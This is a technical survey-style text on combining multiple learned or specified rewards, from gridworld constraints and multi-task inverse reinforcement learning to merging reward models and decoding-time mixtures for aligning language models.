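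A Boolean specification is either satisfied or not, and this lack of degrees helps in one of the earlier lava examples. When the robot had a 20 percent chance of slipping, no choice of lava penalty made it take the careful route to the charger. Under the specification "recharge and never touch lava", the careful route succeeds with probability 0.8, while the shortcut through the lava and staying put always fail. The robot therefore takes the careful route, as the operator wanted.

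But suppose the chance of slipping is 99 percent. The careful route is still worth 0.01 and staying at home is worth 0, so the robot goes. The specification counts staying at home and falling into the lava as equal failures, so the robot has no reason to prefer the harmless one. If it falls in, every continuation is worth 0, and it has no reason to climb out either.

A designer can fix the first fault by maximising the chance of recharging subject to a limit on the chance of touching lava. Someone then has to choose that limit, just as Roy and colleagues ask designers to set acceptable rates. So when the world is random, an agent following a specification may still walk into the lava, which was the original objection to optimising a combination of rewards.

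### Succeeding at both tasks

The intersection of two specifications may be impossible to achieve. In the corridor, a robot in cell 2 can fetch the parcel in one move or reach the dock in two. If the specifications are "fetch the parcel" and "dock within three moves", it can meet either but not both, because doing both takes four moves. Every policy then has a value of zero, which gives the robot no guidance about which task to give up.

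The success rates of separate policies don't show this. Suppose the robot has one policy that fetches a parcel 95 percent of the time and another that docks 95 percent of the time. With those rates, the best joint success rate is 0 if the parcel and the dock are in opposite directions and the battery lasts for one trip, but it may be as high as 95 percent if the parcel is on the way to the dock.

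A single policy that meets each of two specifications in 95 percent of runs is guaranteed to meet both in at least 90 percent. It breaks each one in 5 percent of runs, so it breaks at least one in at most 10 percent, however the failures are related. The guarantee weakens as specifications are added. With ten specifications, each met in 95 percent of runs, the policy is guaranteed to meet all ten in only 50 percent. Keeping the guarantee at 90 percent requires meeting each specification in 99 percent of runs.

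Adding the two 0-or-1 rewards can favour a different policy from intersecting the sets. Suppose policy X meets both rules in 60 percent of runs and neither in the rest, while policy Y always meets the first rule and meets the second in half the runs. An agent that maximises the sum chooses Y, which averages 1.5 against 1.2 for X. An agent rewarded only for meeting both rules chooses X, which does so in 60 percent of runs against 50 percent for Y.

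To find the best joint success rate, the robot has to plan for the intersection itself, with a state that records its position and the memory of every rule. On an 8-by-8 grid, two rules with three memory states each give at most 576 combined states, which are easy to plan over. Ten such rules give up to 3.8 million, before counting time limits. Decision diagrams can often represent these states much more compactly, but the robot still has to plan again for each new combination of rules and each new map.

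## Learning rewards jointly and merging conflicting ones

In the lava gridworld, the robot recognised the lava rule and the drying rule when it scored all the rules together, but it would have rejected both if it had tested them separately. Learning rewards together can help in a similar way, because tasks often share a part that is hard to see in any one of them.

The shared part also matters when adding rewards. Suppose a letter and a parcel lie on the far side of a carpet. Fetching each item has a reward of 2, and dirtying the carpet has a reward of −3. Neither item alone justifies the trip, but one trip for both is worth 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the robot should go. If the robot learned a reward for each errand separately, both rewards would include the carpet penalty, and the trip would be worth −1 under each. Their sum would be −2, and no weighted sum with positive weights would favour the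 trip. The robot has to know which part the two rewards share so that it can count that part once.

### A shared reward for common sense

Glazer and colleagues separate the two parts by assuming that the designer already knows one of them. In Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, each task has a known reward tᵢ, such as 1 for a closed drawer. All tasks also share an unknown "common-sense" reward f for how the robot should behave meanwhile. The method extends Fu and colleagues' AIRL. For task i, its classifier gives a move the probability

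exp(f + tᵢ) / (exp(f + tᵢ) + πᵢ(a|s))

of being the teacher's, where πᵢ is the policy that the robot is learning for that task. Each task has its own policy, but one network supplies f for all of them. The robot then trains on tᵢ + f, and a new task needs only its own known reward added to the same f.

The known rewards also help set the scale of the learned penalty. Suppose the task reward is −1 per minute, crossing the carpet saves two minutes, and the teacher dislikes crossing it by 3 units. Going round is better by 1, so a teacher with a temperature of 1 goes round 73 percent of the time. The log odds of going round are 1, and adding the 2 units of reward for the time saved by crossing gives a learned penalty of 3, which is correct.

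A clumsy teacher with a temperature of 4 goes round only 56 percent of the time. The log odds of going round fall to 0.25, and a method that assumes a temperature of 1 learns a penalty of 2.25. This error is much smaller than in Ben's case, where the whole reward shrank to a quarter.

A second task can remove the error. If crossing saves five minutes there, the same teacher goes round 38 percent of the time, and the method would need a penalty of 4.5 to explain this. No single penalty fits both tasks at a temperature of 1. With an unknown temperature α, the two observations give

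0.25α = penalty − 2 and −0.5α = penalty − 5

so α is 4 and the penalty is 3. Two known task rewards therefore reveal the temperature, which demonstrations of unknown rewards can't do. Glazer and colleagues don't use this possibility, since their classifier fixes the temperature at 1. It also requires the designer to write all the task rewards in the same units. If a new task's reward is −1 per second instead of per minute, a penalty of 3 protects the carpet only from a robot that would save less than three seconds.

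In theory, one task should be enough to learn f. If the temperature is right, the demonstrations determine the total reward up to shaping, and subtracting the known part leaves f. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, however, one task was not enough. One of the common-sense rewards rewarded the arm for moving at a speed of 0.8. After learning from 60,000 demonstrations of a single task, the robot moved correctly, but a new robot trained from scratch on the learned reward did not, even on the same task. The correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18.

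This is probably because the classifier only has to distinguish the teacher from the robot training alongside it. It can be badly wrong about mistakes that robot no longer makes, and a new robot starts out making those mistakes. More varied demonstrations helped a lot.

| Reward learned from | Tested on | Share of the target speed reached |
|---|---|---|
| One task with five targets | new targets in the same task | 82 to 93% |
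| One task with five targets | other tasks | 20 to 50% |
| Six tasks with five targets each | an unseen task | 86% |
| No common-sense reward | the same unseen task | 40% |

A common-sense reward learned from one task was about as useful on other tasks as having none. The reward learned from six tasks transferred well and barely affected the robot's success at the task, which was 98.9 percent. A version that learned the whole reward for each task, instead of being given part of it, succeeded 67.5 percent of the time, even though it also had demonstrations of the test task.

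These results support learning across several tasks, but the common-sense rewards were very simple. A target speed is a single number that applies in every scene, whereas "handle fragile things gently" requires the robot to recognise what is fragile. The robot also had to practise all 30 combinations of task and target during learning.

### Splitting a reward into a task and a constraint

A designer may not know the task reward exactly. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, require only a list of features that it may depend on, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. Their method learns a total reward r from the demonstrations by maximum causal entropy IRL and splits it into a task part and a remainder. The task part is the reward, among those built from the listed features, that minimises

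E[KL(π_task ‖ π)]

where π is the policy for the total reward and π_task is the policy for the task part alone. The remainder is r − r_task, and its negative serves as the cost of breaking a constraint.

This rule attributes as much of the behaviour to the task part as that part can explain, a convention that the demonstrations do not establish. If the designer listed the tray's tilt as a task feature, the task part would include the rule against tilting, leaving nothing useful to transfer. To save computation, the method calculates the task part's value from what the whole policy does next, as in Russell and Zimdars' Sarsa agents.

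On a new task, the robot maximises the new task reward while keeping the learned cost below a threshold. The training algorithm adjusts a multiplier on the cost, as in Roy and colleagues' method. But Jang and colleagues set the threshold to the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations, so nobody has to choose it by hand.

This makes the scale and offset of the learned cost irrelevant. If IRL returns a cost four times too large, or adds 3 to it everywhere, the threshold changes in the same way and the same behaviour remains acceptable. However, the robot has to train again for each task, and the worst step in any demonstration sets the threshold for all later behaviour, so a clumsy teacher loosens the constraint.

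The printed objective also limits only the average cost, although Jang and colleagues want the limit to hold at every step. Suppose the highest demonstrated cost is 1. A robot that incurs a cost of 9 on one step in ten and 0 on the others averages 0.9, so it satisfies the printed limit.

In the main simulation, a tray had to carry an object without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was tested in 6,000 set-ups that included two new objects. It succeeded in up to 89.1 percent of them, and its largest lead over the next best method was 72 percent. The other methods did much worse with new objects, probably because their constraints still contained parts of the original task. A real robot arm that learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar also carried a T-shaped object, but the paper reports no success rates for that test.

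Glazer and colleagues object to constraints in general because constraints can't express a mild preference, such as not wasting electricity. For "don't drop the glasses", a threshold seems better, since no amount of time saved should justify breaking one.

### Sharing without a known split

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that related tasks have similar rewards. Each task has its own weights. Their method uses the usual fitting loop but also pulls each task's weights towards the average across all tasks, with strength λ.

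They tested this on a 9-by-9 grid with lava, grass, dirt, gold and silver. One teacher liked silver, another liked gold, and a third liked both, but they agreed about everything else. Given 1,000 demonstrations from each of two teachers, the method needed two demonstrations from the remaining teacher to find a nearly optimal policy in all five runs. Learning from that teacher alone took at least 50 demonstrations in the best run, and several runs still had negative returns after 100. A λ of 0.1 worked best. With a much smaller λ, the method made little use of the other teachers, and with a much larger one, it depended on them too much.

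The third teacher's reward looks like a combination of the other two, but the method didn't obtain it by combining them. The method failed when it had no demonstrations from the teacher who liked only silver or only gold. Sharing reduced the number of demonstrations each new task needed, but each new combination would presumably still need a few.

Gleave and Habryka also extended the idea to neural networks using AIRL, with worse results. In one test, a car had to reach a flag that might be on either of two hills. AIRL couldn't reliably learn this even from 100 demonstrations of a single task, so they had no reliable single-task method to extend across tasks. They also found that training a new policy from scratch on the learned reward usually failed, six years before Glazer and colleagues reported the same problem.

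More recent work needs less access to the other tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, use demonstrations of related tasks but let the robot practise only the new one. This is more realistic for household robots, since it is easier to keep recordings from a hundred kitchens than to rebuild the kitchens. Their reward for a move from s to s′ is

d(s,a) + λ · (p(s) − p(s′))

where d is a classifier's estimate that the move suits the demonstrated task, and p estimates how many steps the robot is from a state that the teacher visited. On mazes, block stacking and simulated manipulation, the method succeeded 81.2 percent of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competitor for each task.

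The designer sets λ by hand, but this exchange rate is less worrying than the one between Ana's and Ben's tasks. The first term defines the goal, and the second is nearly potential shaping, with −p as the potential, so λ mainly affects how quickly the robot learns to reach that goal.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents MOCI, a method that learns from unlabelled demonstrations by people who have different preferences but obey the same prohibitions. MOCI alternates between guessing which type of person produced each demonstration and updating each type's reward weights. It then forbids the unvisited cell whose prohibition makes the demonstrations most likely.

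Forbidding an unvisited cell never makes the demonstrations less likely. If the current model predicts that a fraction q of trajectories would pass through the cell, forbidding it raises the log-likelihood of each demonstration by −log(1 − q). For a single type of person, a threshold of 0.05 on this increase forbids any unvisited cell with q above about 5 percent, while a threshold of 2 requires q above about 86 percent. The threshold therefore sets how surprising an absence must be to count as a prohibition. In a small grid, MOCI found the forbidden water tiles but also forbade several harmless tiles that nobody had needed to cross.

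MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single type of person. But separating the types seems to have contributed little. In another test with two types, a version of MOCI that assumed only one had an error of 0.027 and the full version had 0.023, with a spread of more than 0.03 between runs. The designer must also supply the number of types. Although a prohibition needs no exchange rate, a robot that serves both types still needs one between their preferences.

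### Two goals or two pieces of evidence

Ana and Ben had different goals, and the robot was supposed to serve both, but two learned rewards can also be attempts to describe the same goal. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that books a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, so one method learns a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings were mostly cheap, so another method learns −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

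| Flight | Reward from her words | Reward from her bookings | Sum | Best choice if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 | less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 | more than $3 |

If the rewards belonged to two people who had to travel together, their sum would be a sensible compromise, assuming the rewards were on comparable scales. Krasheninnikov and colleagues support such sums by citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which applies when each person's utility function is correct.

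But Alice has one preference, and at least one of the rewards describes it wrongly. Any of the four flights might suit her best. The sum selects the two-dollar flight without showing that there is anything to ask her. The assistant needs a probability distribution over her possible rewards.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine learning that Alice only mentioned short flights to impress her friends. The assistant should then discard the first reward. If that reward had been a second traveller's goal, Alice's remark to her friends would be no reason to ignore it. The numbers themselves look the same in both cases, so someone has to tell the robot which case it is in. (Developers who merge reward models for language models face the same question.)

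### When multiplying likelihoods fails

The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible reward by the likelihood of each piece of evidence under that reward. This works if the two models of how Alice produces the evidence are right. If one is wrong, the combined estimate can be worse than an estimate from either piece alone.

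Suppose Alice wants avocado toast, cake or pasta, and all three are equally likely beforehand. One method infers which she wants from what she says, and the other from what she eats.

| | Toast | Cake | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| From her words | 94.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| From her meals | 0.1% | 94.9% | 5% |
| Combined by multiplication | 22% | 22% | 57% |

The combined method favours pasta, even though pasta is improbable under each source alone, because each source gives the other's top option a probability close to zero. This conclusion would be correct if both models were right, but one of them may not account for Alice talking to impress people, or eating cake in moments of weakness.

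A designer can build a chance of failure into the models. If each method has a 10 percent chance of providing no information, the same calculation gives 45 percent for toast, 45 percent for cake and 9 percent for pasta. These probabilities are much more reasonable, but the designer has to guess the chance of failure and what the evidence looks like when a method fails. Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human errors perfectly, and look for a way to fall back to a broader distribution without such a model.

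### Four requirements

The right amount of breadth depends on what the robot does with the distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that it has to act now, can ask questions later, and should avoid ruining options that it might turn out to need. They derive four requirements for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

- **Mixed weights.** Each weight may be wrong independently of the others, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one source or the other.
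- **Intermediate trade-offs.** It should include every exchange rate between those of the two sources. For Alice's flights, this means everything from 11 cents to 9 dollars an hour.
- **Informativeness.** Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the merged rewards should too. In the strong version this holds feature by feature, so if both sources lead a robot to use soap, every merged reward does.
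- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources recommend should come up about equally often, so that a source with large numbers doesn't drown out the other.

The requirement about mixed weights conflicts with strong informativeness. Suppose one source gives cake 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, and the other gives cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. Pasta isn't the best choice under either source's weights. But if each source is wrong only about its favourite, the true weights are cake 0, toast 0 and pasta 1, and pasta is best. A distribution that includes this possibility violates strong informativeness, while one that excludes it violates the requirement about mixed weights.

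### Mixing behaviour instead of rewards

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes what the rewards lead to. It draws one merged reward as follows:

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, a share b of them from an agent that optimises the first reward and the rest from an agent that optimises the second.
3. Run maximum causal entropy IRL on the whole set, as if a single agent had produced it.

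Repeating this gives a distribution. Since IRL matches feature totals, a soft-optimal agent with any of the merged rewards has the totals

b · F₁ + (1 − b) · F₂

where F₁ and F₂ are the totals of the two simulated agents. If both agents use soap equally often, so does every merged agent, which gives strong informativeness. The true return is also a weighted average of what the two original rewards would achieve, so it never falls below the worse of them.

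Potential shaping of the original rewards doesn't affect MIRD's result, because it doesn't change the simulated behaviour. Scale affects the result only by changing how noisy the simulated agents are. MIRD therefore nearly meets the requirement that the result should depend only on what the data determine.

But mixing two behaviours doesn't produce a compromise between them. With Ana's and Ben's rewards, nearly perfect simulated agents park at the charger or the kitchen, so the merged agents almost never use the hallway, which would be the compromise. Avoiding it would be a mistake if the rewards were two goals, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues count it as a virtue when they are two pieces of evidence, since neither source recommended the hallway.

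The merged rewards can also lead to absurd choices outside the setting where the robot learned them. With equal shares and a temperature of 1, the simulated agents nearly always book the nine-dollar or the one-dollar flight. These average five dollars and five hours, which is three dollars more than the two-dollar flight and no faster. The only weights that reproduce this average are about +2.3 per dollar and +2.3 per hour, so the merged reward rises with both price and travel time. This does no harm among the original four flights, because the assistant still books one source's choice or the other's. But if the airline adds a flight that costs 10 dollars and takes 10 hours, the assistant will almost certainly book it.

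This doesn't contradict the guarantee about returns, which covers only the training environment. MIRD also fails the requirement about intermediate trade-offs when the sources conflict on more than one feature. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents using every reward that can be made by taking each weight from one source or the other, instead of just the two original rewards. It covers more possibilities but loses strong informativeness. The number of rewards doubles with each weight on which the sources disagree, so ten disagreements give 1,024.

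### Cake, toast or pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared MIRD with simpler methods in a small simulated kitchen. Flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. The robot plans with a penalty for actions that reduce its ability to optimize the rewards in its distribution. With the conflicting weights for cake, toast and pasta given above, the methods behaved as follows.

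| Method | Merged rewards | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | the sum of the two | made cake or toast at once |
| Weighted averages | averages with random weights | made dough |
| MIRD | IRL on mixed behaviour | made dough |
| MIRD-IF | IRL on behaviour from mixed weights | kept the flour |
| Uniform points | all rewards with mixed weights, equally likely | kept the flour |
| Gaussian | a bell curve around the average | kept the flour |

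Making dough keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. Whether this is better than leaving the flour unused depends on what kinds of errors the sources make, and neither learned reward contains that information. Of these methods, only adding the rewards commits to one dish before anyone has resolved the conflict.

The Gaussian method was too cautious. When both sources favored cake, it was the only method that made none, because its bell curve included rewards under which cake is bad. In another test, one source favored only toast and the other only cake, with weights of very different sizes. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor the food with the larger weight, though they sometimes did nothing.

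These experiments are illustrations more than evidence about real robots. The kitchen is tiny, its dynamics are known, and every merged reward requires a full run of IRL. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also didn't test one of the distributions' two main uses, which is helping a robot ask better questions. If the robot can easily ask Alice, even a crude distribution that shows the conflict may be enough.

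### One reward per environment

Multiplying likelihoods works better when each source claims less. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), from which MIRD takes its name, treats a hand-written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the environments that the designer had in mind. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use this idea to let a designer write a separate reward for each training environment. They assume that the designer chooses reward θᵢ for environment i with probability

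P(θᵢ | θ) = exp(β · R(ξᵢ; θ)) / Zᵢ(θ)

where θ is the true reward, ξᵢ is the best trajectory under θᵢ in that environment, and R(ξᵢ; θ) is its true return. The number β sets how careful the designer is, and Zᵢ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written. Multiplying these probabilities by a prior gives a distribution over the true reward, and the robot plans with its average.

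The two lava maps from the earlier calculation show why this differs from averaging the written rewards. The robot took the safe route on the first map if the penalty was above 2.1, and on the second if it was above 5.8. A designer who tunes the penalty separately for each map might choose 3 and 7. The average, 5, sends the robot through the lava on the second map.

For a careful designer, the formula treats the 3 as evidence that the penalty is above about 2.1, and the 7 as evidence that it is above about 5.8. Any penalty above about 5.8 is consistent with both. If the prior is uniform up to 10, the average is about 7.9, which is safe on both maps. The result still depends on the prior, because the two maps provide no way to distinguish a penalty of 8 from one of 80.

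Ratner and colleagues asked people to design rewards for grid worlds and for a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 percent less time than tuning one reward for all of them at once, and the result lost 69.8 percent less reward in new environments. People also found designing separate rewards easier. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise the two approaches performed about equally well.

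The participants saw the behaviour that the true reward would produce and had to write a reward that reproduced it. Real designers must judge for themselves whether the behaviour is right. If one overlooks a mistake on a single map, the formula treats the bad reward as strong evidence, and multiplication can go wrong as it did with Alice's pasta.

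## Combining reward models for language models

Developers of language models often combine learned rewards because they want responses that are helpful, harmless and accurate at once. A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model itself, that scores a response to a prompt. It usually learns from comparisons, in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, instead of from demonstrations. Each criterion usually has its own reward model, and the combined reward is a weighted sum of the scores. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) also uses this set-up.

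### What comparisons determine

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y to response y′ for prompt x with probability

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 2 points therefore means people choose the better response 88 percent of the time. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any number C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x changes none of the predictions. Comparisons thus leave one unknown number per prompt, just as IRL leaves one per state.

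C(x) doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses to a prompt, because it adds the same amount to each response's total. It can change the ranking when the rewards are combined by taking their minimum, as with Ana's and Ben's rewards.

The scale is ambiguous too, as with Ben's joystick. If people pick the better response only 62 percent of the time, the learned difference in reward is 0.5 instead of 2, whether the raters were careless or the two responses were nearly equally good. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives differences in scale and calibration as a reason not to trust reward weights.

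One repair, called GDPO, standardises each reward over a group of responses to the same prompt before adding the rewards. Subtracting the group's average removes C(x). But dividing by the group's spread has the same fault as rescaling Ana's and Ben's rewards, because a difference of 0.01 in harmlessness can then count as much as a difference of 3 in helpfulness.

### Soft optimality around a reference model

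Developers rarely let a model maximise a learned reward freely, because it then finds responses that score well and read badly. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The new model π maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

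where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If π* stands for this solution, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at π = π*.

This is soft optimality with temperature β, except that the agent's default is the reference model's distribution instead of a uniform one. Todorov's agents incurred the same kind of penalty for changing how the world would evolve without control. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

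The formula also works backwards, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this cancellation to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### An exact rule for whole responses

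Suppose a developer has trained one model for each of two rewards, with the same reference model and the same β, and now wants the best model for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, with weights that add up to 1. Treat a whole response as a single action. Then

π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β) = (π_ref · exp(r₁/β))^w₁ · (π_ref · exp(r₂/β))^w₂

because the two powers of π_ref multiply to π_ref. Each bracket is proportional to one of the trained models, so the best model is

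π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂

This geometric mixture is exact, just as averaging Q-functions is exact for a task with one decision. The constants C(x) cancel when the probabilities are normalized. If the developer used different penalties β₁ and β₂, the exponents become w₁β₁/β and w₂β₂/β, and π_ref is raised to whatever power makes all the exponents add up to 1. The developer knows these numbers, unlike Ben's temperature, which nobody knew, but the noise of the human raters is still hidden in r₁ and r₂.

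### One token at a time

Nobody can add up probabilities over all possible responses. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combining the two models' probabilities for the next token is much easier. This is only an approximation, because it ignores disagreement about later tokens.

Suppose two models advise someone with a headache. Both start with "Take" 60 percent of the time and otherwise answer "Rest". After "Take", one model almost always continues with "ibuprofen" and the other with "aspirin".

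| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Exact mixture | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take ibuprofen | 59.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% | 30% |
| Take aspirin | 0.6% | 59.4% | 11.5% | 30% |
| Rest | 40% | 40% | 77% | 40% |

"Rest" is the only response that both models often give, so the exact mixture ranks it highest. The token-by-token mixture ranks "Take" above "Rest" because both models do, even though they tend to follow "Take" with different words. Averaging Q-functions causes the same overestimate. An exact correction would multiply the weight of "Take" by 0.2, the overlap between the two models' continuations.

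In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the effect in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that suit both. Token-by-token mixing gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because words like "a" are likely to come first under either prompt.

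They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asks for a favourite "physicist and author". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the exact mixture's probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token mixture's. This test used one pair of prompts on an old model, so it shows that the error can be large but not how large it usually is.

Chan and colleagues correct the token-by-token error with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several responses in parallel. It gives each partial response a weight that corrects for the error, and occasionally drops responses with low weights and copies those with high ones. As the number of responses grows, the method converges to the exact mixture. The main experiments used ten responses at a time, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Combining two prompts or two models usually beat the better of the two alone, though not on multiple-choice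 questions.

The experiments also compared different operations, and taking the minimum of the models' probabilities did best overall. Averaging the probabilities of whole responses can never beat the better model, because the accuracy of the mixture is just the average of the two accuracies. Products and minimums can beat it, since they favour responses to which both models give high probability. Taking the minimum of probabilities also avoids the problem with taking the minimum of rewards, because scaling each model's probabilities to add up to 1 has already removed C(x).

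*Routing by Reaching* (2026) finds a similar error in GFlowNets, models that build an object step by step with a probability proportional to its reward. Mixing the steps of two GFlowNets did not produce the intended distribution, but weighting each model by its probability of reaching the current partial object came much closer.

### Mixing models while they write

Developers have still used the approximation, which takes little compute. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) mixes a trained model with its reference model, token by token, to imitate training with a stronger or weaker penalty. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several rewards. Its method, MOD, picks the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities at each step.

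Shi and colleagues prove that small errors in the separate models cause only a limited loss in the mixture. But their bound applies to the mixture of whole responses, so it doesn't cover the error in the headache example. They list as a limitation that working token by token may degrade performance.

The main alternative was rewarded soups, a 2023 method that averages the parameters of the separately trained models instead of their predictions, so it needs only one model at run time. Shi and colleagues prove that no average of the parameters is guaranteed to be optimal for the weighted reward. They tested both methods on versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, MOD's overall reward was 12.8 percent higher than that of rewarded soups. Retraining on the weighted sum still did better at balancing harmlessness and humour.

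They also mixed three existing models, trained for coding, safety and general quality.

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic output | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 53.0 | 44 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

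The last mixture beats the coding model on every measure, but the equal mixture is worse at coding than any of the three models it combines. Someone still has to find good weights, though trying new ones requires no training.

Weights can also be negative, which acts roughly as a "not". Giving a weight of 5 to a model trained to be helpful and −4 to one trained to be safe lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9. Someone with access to the token probabilities of a model trained to be safe can therefore use them to help produce unsafe text.

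By 2026, newer work was trying to improve on MOD and rewarded soups. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) classes both as methods that train once per objective, and instead trains a single model that takes the user's weights as an input. This avoids the token-by-token approximation, much as the conditional Q-function avoided the need to learn a correction in robotics.

Liang and colleagues keep the mixing but make it part of training. They propose mixing policies instead of rewards, although the exact rule shows that the two have the same optimum and differ in how training reaches it. Their method, PRISM, learns one policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for responses that fail on any criterion. It multiplies the reward policies, each raised to a chosen power, and divides by a power of the negative policy. All the policies share one network and differ mainly in a short learned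 prefix.

PRISM also adds up its policies' predictions token by token. The paper treats the normalising factor as the same for every token, which is true for whole responses but not for partial ones. Because the mixture generates the responses used in training, training may correct part of the error.

In one test, small models received rewards for answering science questions correctly and in the right format. The scores below are averages across two benchmarks for format, accuracy, and both together.

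| Starting model | Rewards added | Rewards multiplied | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The paper prints 71.3 for PRISM in the second row, but the component scores it reports average 65.9. PRISM leads in every row, but by a wide margin only for the first model. Most of that margin comes from format. On the harder benchmark, 81 percent of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 26 percent of GDPO's, while PRISM's accuracy was 33 percent and GDPO's was 28 percent. Multiplying rewards, which acts as a logical "and" when each is 0 or 1, did worse than adding them for two of the three models.

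### Good on every criterion

All these methods aim at a weighted sum, which lets a response make up for being harmful by being very helpful. Wang and colleagues look for a sum that represents a logical "and", so that the model writes responses that are good on every criterion. They call a response good on a criterion if people would prefer it to some reference response.

The derivation takes three steps. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response, given that it is good, is proportional to

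π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x,y)

Training with the penalty and β = 1 gives π_ref · exp(reward), so the reward should be log P(good | x,y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of beating the reference response is σ(r − r_ref), so the right reward for one criterion is log σ(r − r_ref). If the judgements on different criteria are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add up:

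combined reward = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

Subtracting the reference score removes C(x), since both scores contain it. Suppose two responses have the following scores after this subtraction.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 6, −2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Raw sum | 4 | 3 |
| Chance of being good on each | 99.8%, 11.9% | 81.8%, 81.8% |
| Chance of being good on both | 11.9% | 66.8% |
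| Transformed sum | −2.13 | −0.40 |

The raw sum is higher for A, which is probably harmful, but the transformed sum is higher for B. Each transformed reward rises almost one for one with the raw score far below the reference and is nearly flat far above it, so extra helpfulness can't make up for harm.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a response has an 80 percent chance of being good on each of two criteria, the formula gives a 64 percent chance that it is good on both, but the true figure could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. Wang and colleagues say the separate rewards can't determine the true figure. The assumption also matters when criteria overlap. If one reward model covers harmlessness and another covers politeness, an insult counts twice, as did the carpet penalty that two errands shared.

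Choosing the reference responses is another way of setting the exchange rate. If the developer raises the helpfulness reference by 4 points, the scores become (2, −2) for A and (−2.5, 1.5) for B. The transformed sums are then −2.25 and −2.78, so A now scores higher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference acts as a weight. Still, it is easier for a person to judge whether a response is better than the reference than whether something is worth 0.6 units of helpfulness.

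The transformation doesn't reveal whether the raters were careless or indifferent, but it doesn't need to, because its definition of "good" depends only on how likely people are to prefer the response to the reference. A criterion still counts for less when its raters are noisy.

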